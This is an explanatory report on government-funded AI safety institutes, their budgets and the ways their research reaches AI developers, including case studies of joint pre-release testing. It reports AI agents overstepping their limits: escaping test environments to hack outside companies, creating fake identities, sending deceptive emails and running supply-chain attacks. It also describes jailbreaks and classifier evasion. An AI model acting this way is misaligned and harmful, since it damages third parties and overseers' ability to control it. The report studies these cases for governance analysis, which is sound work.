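# Public Funding of AI Safety Research and Its Influence on AI Developers

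## What governments fund and what counts as influence

Public funding of AI safety research is government money for studying how advanced AI systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent both. These systems are large general-purpose models, like those that power chatbots and coding agents. A handful of companies train and release nearly all of the strongest models, and these developers also do their own safety research. Governments became seriously involved in 2023, when the UK and the US announced bodies to study the models directly.

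Most of these public bodies cannot compel companies to act. Even when a government scientist finds a serious flaw in a model and documents it well, the model will not change unless the developer decides to act or lawmakers turn the finding into a rule. The size of a safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how much safer AI systems become.

### Institutes and grants

Governments fund AI safety research mainly by running their own research bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, and by giving grants to outside researchers.

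The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the largest example of in-house work. In one recent project, its staff compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

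The same institute's Challenge Fund offered grants for work on open questions such as how to prevent misuse of AI or keep critical systems from failing. The UK government put £5 million into the fund, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000.

The difference between in-house and grant-funded researchers matters for influence because they have access to different information. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute examine some models before public release, and the institute describes its access to developers' methods as privileged. An outside academic on a £200,000 grant usually works with what is already public. But the academic can normally publish everything, while an institute has to protect commercial secrets and sometimes national security.

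Governments also give away computing time, which works like a grant. The US has run a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, since 2024. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, worried that the cost of computing would otherwise leave advanced research to large companies working in private.

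### The main bodies

The institute model spread quickly from Britain. In April 2023 the UK announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute soon after. The US announced its own institute in November 2023, the month of the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. The main work of all three is testing models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups them together as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy more broadly and have no regulatory powers.

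The UK institute has grown well beyond the rest of the cluster. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in its July 2026 annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. The government promised an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release of 24 October, but the Treasury attached no period to that sum, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. The government is also breaking up DSIT and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

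The US center (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is much smaller and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, the same amount that Araujo and colleagues recorded two years earlier. A bill that cleared the House committee in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Oddly, the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based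 spends much less on this than Britain does. As a result, much of the evidence about public testing comes from one institute in London.

| Body | Began | Parent | Staff and money | Date of money figure | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (moving from DSIT) | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | 2026 | None |
| US: CAISI | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | About a dozen staff in 2024; up to $10 million a year | 2026 | None |
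| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Budget unclear | 2024 | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37 million to set up | 2022 | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | 2024 | None |

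The older figures in the table may be out of date. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at £100 million for the period to 2030, and it now gets two thirds of that every year. The other bodies' funding may have changed just as much. Some of the amounts also cover different things. The €46.5 million, for example, was for setting up an office that oversees the whole European AI market, not only the safety of advanced models.

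France also has an AI evaluation center, which emphasizes innovation more than the British model does. China has an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it and could not tell whether its members would have done the listed projects anyway.

### Expertise and legal power

The EU AI Office is the exception in the table's last column. It tests models and talks to the other institutes as a peer, but its main job is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, the office can request information from model providers and sanction those that break the rules, and it is legally guaranteed comprehensive access to models. The UK institute has to negotiate its access, usually through a voluntary agreement, in which a developer gives a public body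 access or information without a legal duty to do so.

Legal power does not guarantee results. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. Narayan used this history to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. That seems right, but the UK institute lacks the legal backing those inspectors had. It has over a hundred specialists and far more capacity than the inspectorate, but no statute to enforce.

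### Public money beside the developers' money

Public research may be too small to matter next to the companies it studies. Ideally, we would compare public funding with what developers spend on safety. The Treasury's October package allows a cruder comparison. It includes a new government laboratory for using AI to detect biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting with up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models.

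Two developers have offered a single public project in one country about three times the yearly budget of the UK institute, which has the largest known annual budget in the table. The UK institute is therefore not going to outspend the companies. The OECD essay notes that publicly funded institutes also have to compete with rich companies for the same engineers, and that the UK opened an office in San Francisco to be near them.

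The figure shows much less about safety. The companies set the price of their own credits, and serving the models probably costs them less than £200 million. The credits also pay for biosecurity work, which is different from making the companies' own models safe. The public figure of £66 million understates the institute's resources, since it also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. More spending also doesn't necessarily bring more influence. A few testers can find a hole in a safeguard (a measure that makes a model harder to misuse) in days, and everyone who uses the model benefits if the developer closes it, but the same testers could have little influence if they spent years on a question that no developer ever asks.

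The credits raise a different concern, because a public laboratory that relies on free models from two companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics had already raised a similar concern about the early institutes. Araujo and colleagues report that the institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality.

### A ladder of influence

Influence here means a change in a developer's behavior that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without publicly funded work. Many things that look like influence do not meet this definition, and an invented case can illustrate the steps.

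Suppose a tester at a public institute discovers that a certain style of prompt gets a new model past its safeguards and into helping with a cyberattack. For the discovery to make anyone safer, a sequence of things has to happen:

1. The developer knows of the finding. Someone at the company who could act on it has received it and understood it.
2. The developer uses it. Engineers reproduce the attack, for instance, or add it to the company's own tests.
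3. The developer changes a model or a procedure. It retrains the model, adds a filter, delays a release or alters the way it tests.
4. The developer keeps the change, including in the next model and when the change becomes expensive or annoying to customers.
5. Harm falls. Fewer attacks succeed, or they do less damage, than would otherwise have been the case.

Influence, as defined above, begins with the change in the third step. A law can produce that change in a developer directly, since a company that has to comply may never read the research behind the rule.

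Evidence of influence gets weaker at each step, from a developer knowing of a finding, to using it, to changing a model because of it. Knowledge is easy to establish, because the institute can keep a record of what it sent. Use happens inside the company, so outsiders rely on the developer to report it, and the developer has some reason to mention the cases that make it look cooperative and leave out the reports that nobody opened. When a model does change, there are usually several causes, such as the company's own testers, outside contractors, customers' complaints, and perhaps a newspaper story, and an institute that needs its budget renewed has a reason to claim the credit.

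Persistence is even harder to establish, because developers replace their models every few months and a fix in one model may not survive the training of its successor. Someone has to run the old attack on the new model and report the result. An institute without legal powers can do that before release only if the developer gives it access again.

The fifth step is reducing harm, which is the purpose of the whole effort, but nobody can measure it well. Serious misuse is rare, or at least rarely detected, and a disaster that did not happen leaves no record. People who want to do harm can also switch to other models. In the UK institute's comparison of open and closed models, open models reached the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. If that lag holds, a better safeguard on a closed model may hold back a determined attacker for about that long, after which the attacker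 can download an equivalent open model and remove its protections. A few months' delay can still be very valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software. But delaying attackers is a more modest achievement than making the model safe, and a developer could complete the first four steps perfectly and achieve nothing more than a delay.

The ladder also misses influence that leaves no finding to trace. A developer that expects a government test may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, so that the testers find nothing. This is plausible but very hard to prove, and an institute could use it to explain away any lack of visible results.

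### Agreements, tests and downloads

Official accounts of the institutes mostly report their activities rather than their influence on developers. DSIT's annual report cites the UK institute's tests of more than 30 models, its access agreements with the major developers, its staff numbers and the wide use of Inspect, its free software for testing models. DSIT files the institute's work under an objective called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator it lists there is the percentage of UK adults who report having met potentially harmful online content in a four-week period, which could change for reasons unrelated to the safety of AI models.

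A signed agreement shows that a developer is willing to give outsiders access, but not what kind of access they will get. The OECD essay distinguishes between using a model through the same kind of interface that customers have and examining its internal workings, and between testing it before and after the training that shapes its behaviour. Agreements announced in similar terms can differ on both points. Even with excellent access, testers may finish too late to affect a release, or find a problem that the developer decides to accept. The UK institute's recent research memorandum with Google DeepMind may well produce something useful, but so far it establishes only an intention to work together.

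Download counts for testing software are even weaker evidence of influence. They include downloads by students and by automated systems that fetch a new copy every time they run. A developer might install Inspect and run it on every model, but never change a model in response. A developer might also build a good idea from Inspect into its own private tools without appearing in the count.

### What would have happened anyway

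The definition of influence depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the public work, which nobody can observe. In the invented case above, suppose the developer fixed the flaw the day after the institute's report arrived. The institute's contribution depends on when the developer's own testers would have found the flaw, and the visible events would be the same whatever the answer. If the testers would have found it three weeks later, the institute contributed three weeks of protection. If they would never have found it, the contribution lasts as long as the fix does.

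Public work has a stronger claim to influence when nobody else could have done it. Some tests draw on intelligence or secret information about weapons, and, as the OECD essay points out, only government bodies with the right clearance may run them. Many capable people outside government, including some employed by developers, can search for general ways around a model's safeguards, so it is much more plausible that someone else would soon have found the same weaknesses.

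Public work can also take up researchers who would have been valuable elsewhere. The UK institute has hired from leading AI companies. One of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, used to be a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI. If people like these had stayed in industry, some of them might have done safety work inside a company, where nobody has to persuade a developer to read the results. A fair estimate of the institute's influence would subtract what they would have achieved there, which is unknown for most of them.

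## Why a company may ignore public safety research

A developer can accept a public finding and still leave its model unchanged without acting in bad faith. The company pays for the fix and waits for it, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. There can also be good scientific reasons to doubt that an outsider's result applies to a model the outsider has never examined.

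### Harm to other people

When an AI system causes damage, the developer usually bears only part of the cost. Economists call the rest a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party that caused it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give this as one reason why governments shouldn't leave safety to the companies. They add that the harm might exceed what a developer could pay in compensation. Beyond that point, a larger disaster doesn't increase the company's financial loss, because the company can't lose more than it has.

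In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Neither victim was responsible for OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI also bore some of the harm, because the incident forced it to pause its own training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

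Anthropic described a more extreme case when it filed to sell shares to the public that October. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so this focus is not improper, but it shows that a company has to count losses to its investors and can leave out losses to other people.

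### Delay

A fix also takes time, during which a rival may release first. Even a filter that an engineer writes in an afternoon may need a week of testing to make sure it doesn't block legitimate customers, and a flaw that comes from training may require more training.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition in July for an international way to slow development, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

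Competition can also lead a company to drop a safety commitment it has already made. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework describing which risks it tests for and how it responds, and committed to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cited competitors in explaining the change. Anthropic still chose to delay training nine months later, so it remained somewhat willing to slow down even without the commitment.

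### Results that don't carry over

Outside researchers often lack the model, computing power and internal records they would need to convince a developer. Schuett and colleagues assume in their proposals that even regulators have limited expertise and access to information. An academic may therefore study a smaller open model and hope the result holds for a larger closed one. But the closed model was trained differently and may have extra filters, so the developer's engineers can reasonably reply that they don't know whether the problem exists in their system.

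Some risks arise from a developer's internal use of its models, which outsiders can't observe with a customer account. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warned that misbehavior in this internal work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. An institute might be able to observe such work, but only with access that developers can refuse or delay. A developer can therefore withhold a model and then discount the research because the researchers didn't have it.

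Results also go out of date. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the most advanced models. They cited assessments that found no meaningful increase in biological risk from existing systems, but expected later systems to be more dangerous. By October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was discussing three successive newer models from Anthropic, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A result about Claude 3 would be of little use to a company deciding whether to release one of these.

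In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar complaint about political institutions, writing that in four years models went from barely managing one sensible line of code to producing most of the code that the big developers' programmers used to write. A researcher who spends one of those years on an experiment and another getting it published has the same problem as a legislature, because the models change before the work is finished. The problem is much worse for findings about a particular model than for methods. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may fail on the next, but a good procedure for finding such prompts can be run again on every new model.

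### Absorptive capacity

Even a relevant and timely result needs somebody inside the company who can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability and defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* puts the number of works citing the idea in its first 20 years at over 10,000.

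Cohen and Levinthal's main claim is that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm also needs relevant background knowledge, and it gets much of it by doing its own research. Research therefore produces both new findings and the ability to understand other people's findings.

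A company needs more than one well-read expert to use public research. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, who follows work outside the firm and explains what matters to colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation. The people who apply a result also have to know the firm's own products and routines, which take a newcomer time to learn. At an AI developer, a safety researcher might understand a public report perfectly, but somebody who knows the training process still has to work out what to change.

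A firm that neglects a fast-moving field can fall so far behind that it doesn't recognize the signs that the field has become important. It then goes on neglecting the field, and catching up becomes more expensive every year. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and suggest that it may explain some cases of "not invented here", the habit of rejecting ideas from outside. Such a firm may be ignorant of the field rather than arrogant, and neglecting it may even have been a sensible way to save money at the time.

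To test the theory, Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with federal data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. The data roughly matched this prediction. The importance of universities as a source of knowledge had a stronger positive association with a firm's research spending than the importance of government laboratories did, and the importance of government laboratories had a stronger one than that of suppliers of materials or equipment. Cohen and Levinthal had predicted this order because suppliers aim their knowledge more closely at the firm's needs.

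This evidence is indirect because it measures what firms spent on research and can't show whether any of them used a particular government finding. It also comes from factories half a century ago. But the point about aim seems likely to hold for AI. A developer that reads a general paper on deception in language models still has to work out what it means for its own system. If an institute tests the developer's model and sends over the prompts that made it fail, it has already done much of that work.

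The leading AI developers do a great deal of research, so they probably employ many such people and are far from complete lockout. But much AI research isn't about safety. Reich (2025), a political philosopher who had worked at the US institute, estimated in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that fewer than 10% of recent papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, mentioned safety or security in their abstracts. Companies hire from this field. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, and that dozens had already moved. These people might make the company much better at using outside work, though they could also be too busy with its own.

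### No power to compel

These obstacles matter more because most public bodies can't require a company to respond, though the EU AI Office can. In the US, Amodei was still asking in November 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further, arguing that more safety research without more regulation leaves a reckless company in the lead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In its account, cautious developers voluntarily adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless developers ignore them and build better models. Those models attract investment, which helps the reckless developers improve even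 faster.

The argument depends on safety measures being expensive. Its author concedes that its weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a company down, and that research could make safety testing cheaper. A cautious company could adopt cheap measures without losing its lead, and even a reckless company might adopt them. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about research that produces only expensive demands, and a reason for public bodies to work on making safety measures cheaper.

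### A decision rule

A simple rule brings most of these reasons together. A company adopts a safeguard when

rL + G > C + dV

where:

- r is the cut in the probability of a serious incident
- L is the company's own loss from such an incident
- G is whatever else the company gains, such as a better reputation
- C is the cost of making the fix
- d is the number of days by which the fix delays release
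- V is the value to the company of each day

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a public institute proposes a filter that would cut the probability of an incident by 0.5 percentage points. An incident would cost the company $2 billion, so the filter would reduce expected losses by $10 million, and G adds $5 million. The filter costs $3 million and delays release by 10 days, at $2 million a day. The total benefit is $15 million and the total cost is $23 million, so the company declines.

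Now suppose the loss to society, including the company, would be $20 billion. Cutting the probability by the same 0.5 percentage points is worth $100 million, more than four times the full cost of the fix. As before, the fix is worth making, but the company has no financial reason to make it.

The institute might do better to make the filter easier to install than to publish a more alarming report. If its engineers reduce C to $1 million and the delay to 4 days, the total cost falls to $9 million. The company's benefit is still $15 million, so it adopts the filter even though its values and legal duties haven't changed.

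The invented value of a day is low for a large developer. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). A day's delay would cost less than that, because customers go on paying for the older models while they wait. If waiting cost even 5% of daily revenue, though, V would be $4.5 million, and the 4-day version of the filter would fail the test as well.

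Each channel by which public research reaches developers changes different terms of the rule:

| Channel | Terms | How it can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of models | r, d | Give managers evidence about the risk; an early test leaves time for a fix before the planned release |
| Free evaluation software and benchmarks | C, d | Save the company from building its own tests |
| Standards and company policies | L, G | Give injured people something to cite in court and customers something to ask for |
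| Law | L, V | Adds penalties; can make competitors wait as well |
| Grants and movement of staff | r, C | Produce evidence and cheaper fixes; bring in people who understand the work |

Part of V, the value of a day, comes from beating competitors, and a law that delays every company removes that part. In the original example, if V fell from $2 million to $1 million, the cost would drop to $13 million and the company would adopt the filter without any threat of a fine. If V stayed at $2 million, an expected fine of a little over $8 million for refusing would be enough to make the company adopt it.

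### Reasons to welcome outside work

So far this report has treated G as a minor term, and a defender of the companies could fairly object to that. Reich thought the White House easily persuaded developers to accept voluntary testing in 2023 because testing was in their interest. A company that lets the government examine its models can say that it isn't the only one evaluating them. It may also have some protection against liability if something later goes wrong. To Reich's knowledge, no company had left the arrangement by March 2025, even after a change of president.

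Customers may push companies in the same direction. According to the forum post, businesses might prefer safer suppliers to avoid leaks of their data, and investors might avoid a company likely to have a public disaster. But the post argues that investors probably don't care very much, since they would otherwise already be pressing for stronger safety rules. Anthropic's six-week delay is slight evidence against this. At the invented $2 million a day, six weeks would cost $84 million, yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors plainly didn't panic, though one morning's share price can't show that the delay caused the rise.

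Employees can matter as much as investors, since a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Leaders who care about other people's losses also don't follow the rule exactly. In the first version of the example, people outside the company stand to lose $18 billion. If managers weigh that loss even a tenth as heavily as the company's own, they count $3.8 billion in losses instead of $2 billion. The benefit then rises to $24 million, just above the $23 million cost, so the company adopts the slow, expensive version of the filter.

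G can also be negative. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it told investors that the dispute might deter customers.

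Another problem with the defense is that a company can get several of these benefits just by being tested, without fixing anything. Reich worried that people would mistake the US institute's narrow tests for a stamp of safety, though its staff always took care to deny that they were one. If the public gives a developer credit for allowing tests and never asks what the testers found, that credit adds nothing to G for any particular fix.

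### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a value for r, which nobody knows. With the original figures, the company should adopt the filter if it cuts the probability of an incident by more than 0.9 percentage points. A safety researcher who believes the cut is 1 point and a product manager who believes it is 0.5 will reach opposite conclusions, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. Past incidents won't show who is right, because telling such small probabilities apart would take hundreds of comparable releases. The decision may then depend on who has more authority or who has to prove their case.

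The rule also assumes a single decision-maker with steady priorities. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A safety team may have the formal power to stop a release but find it very hard to use at the end of a bad quarter.

V also depends on competitors, so it isn't a fixed price per day. A ten-day delay may cost a company almost nothing if no competitor is close, but a great deal if a rival releases on the ninth day and signs the customers first. Companies don't know each other's schedules, so a manager who fears losing customers to a rival may reject a delay that would have been harmless.

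Some companies never make the calculation. If nobody on the staff understands the institute's report, nobody estimates r, and the report has no effect even when the fix would have paid for itself.

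## How a government test leads to a change in a model

The most detailed evidence that government testers have changed an AI system dates from September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published that day, describe how the companies let the UK institute and the US center (CAISI) attack their safeguards. The UK institute published a much shorter statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the next day. Nearly all the detail comes from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success, but their accounts are specific enough to follow a test from the agreement to the fix.

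### Agreement and access

A test starts with a voluntary agreement. The US institute signed one with each company in 2024, and its parent body, NIST, announced that it would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Anthropic's collaboration began with consultations and grew into repeated testing at several stages of a model's development.

Testers' access determines what they can find. A customer who attacks a chatbot usually sees only a refusal and can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. For its work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal rules on what counts as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning its monitoring models wrote while judging conversations. OpenAI turned off some protections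 so the testers could examine others separately, and it also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Anthropic let both governments attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get around a model's rules. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. They could also see the score the classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell from a falling score that an attack was getting closer to working even while the classifiers still blocked it.

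Access like this makes a test more thorough but less realistic. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages and would have much more trouble finding some of the same flaws. Counting the flaws found in such a test therefore overstates how exposed the public product is. For the company, the thoroughness is worth the loss of realism, because it can repair weaknesses that an outsider might have needed months to find.

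The testers also have to protect the outside world from the model, and in July 2026 the UK institute failed. During its cybersecurity tests, AI agents took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organizations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviors, helped GitHub remove what the agents had left behind, and disclosed the incident. On October 1, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

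### Choosing what to attack

Government testers tend to pick risks where secret or specialist knowledge helps, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In July CAISI looked at whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent.

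The British testers used OpenAI's own policies to define biological misuse, so they could find out how well the safeguards enforced those policies. They would not have counted dangerous help as a failure if the policies allowed it.

The UK testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. These matter more than a trick that extracts a single bad answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, explains that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

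### Reports and fixes

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. Anthropic didn't publish a count, but it described several kinds of weakness and what it did about them.

| Testers and target | Weaknesses | Changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a session | OpenAI fixed both | One business day |
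| UK institute: OpenAI's biological safeguards | Universal jailbreaks; gaps in the product's configuration | Product fixes, changes to enforcement, further training of classifiers | No fix times given; roughly weekly meetings |
| Both: Anthropic's classifiers | Hidden instructions and disguised requests that the classifiers missed | Patches, better detection, a new safeguard architecture | No fix times given; daily contact in critical phases |

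The American test of ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version. Its staff found two flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. They then got around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

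This case almost certainly reaches the third step of the ladder of influence, a change in the product. OpenAI had already released the product, calls the flaws novel, and fixed them within a business day of hearing about them. Under the decision rule, the choice was also easy, since the fix was evidently quick and postponed no launch. The case shows that a developer will fix an embarrassing flaw when the fix is quick, but a developer might respond very differently to a finding that called for three more months of training.

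Anthropic made what sounds like the most substantial change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a way Anthropic's detection methods missed. The company says it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that attack. A redesign can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it is more likely than a patch to carry over to the next model. But Anthropic gives no dates for the work and doesn't say whether its engineers were already considering a redesign.

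### Retesting and publication

After a fix, testers have to attack the system again. The UK institute repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds. By the end, according to OpenAI, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while the attacker was still developing it. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI says the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. In its own statement, the institute confirmed that it had in-depth access but did not give its judgment of the result.

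In the spring of 2026, researchers at the UK institute tested GPT-5.5. They needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

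OpenAI reran historical jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found no material loss of protection. The fourth step of the ladder requires this kind of check, but OpenAI ran it itself and doesn't say how many of the old attacks came from government testers.

The final step is publication, which the institute mostly skipped for a long time. In December 2025, after two years of testing, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the institute had so far shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. Limiting publication makes sense because a public description of an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers, but it also means that the known cases are mostly ones the companies chose to describe.

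NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", but its evidence was the two companies' blog posts, so this official praise is weaker evidence of those improvements than it seems.

### Tests that measure ability

Many government tests measure what a model can do rather than look for flaws, so a high score gives the developer nothing obvious to fix.

The first joint British and American pre-release tests were evaluations of this broader kind. The two institutes published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and of OpenAI's o1 on December 18. The tests are historically important because they showed that two governments could examine a commercial model together before its release. They are weak evidence of influence, though, because an evaluation report records how a model performed, not what the company did in response.

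The same goes for the UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither model could complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

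Results like these can still lead a developer to release a model to fewer people, or to add safeguards before release, if they show that the model is better at hacking than the developer thought. But the developer will usually have run its own hacking tests, so the government's results may only confirm a decision it has already made.

### GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra had a far more awkward result for OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, AI systems had attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests, including the institute's own. Before Astra's release, the institute checked whether the model would do the same. This time other AI models simulated the entire environment, so Astra could not reach any real system. The testers gave it a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. They also asked for OpenAI's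 cyber classifiers to be turned off so that they could see what the model would attempt without them.

Astra often attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise. These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach the people who rely on it. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented identities to submit malicious code and sometimes argued against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as consent.

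OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before the institute's full report, gives a lower figure of 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two documents may cover different runs or count different things. Clearer instructions helped a lot in both. In the card, an explicit ban on internet use cut the number to 2 of 500. In the later report, stating the limits more plainly cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack.

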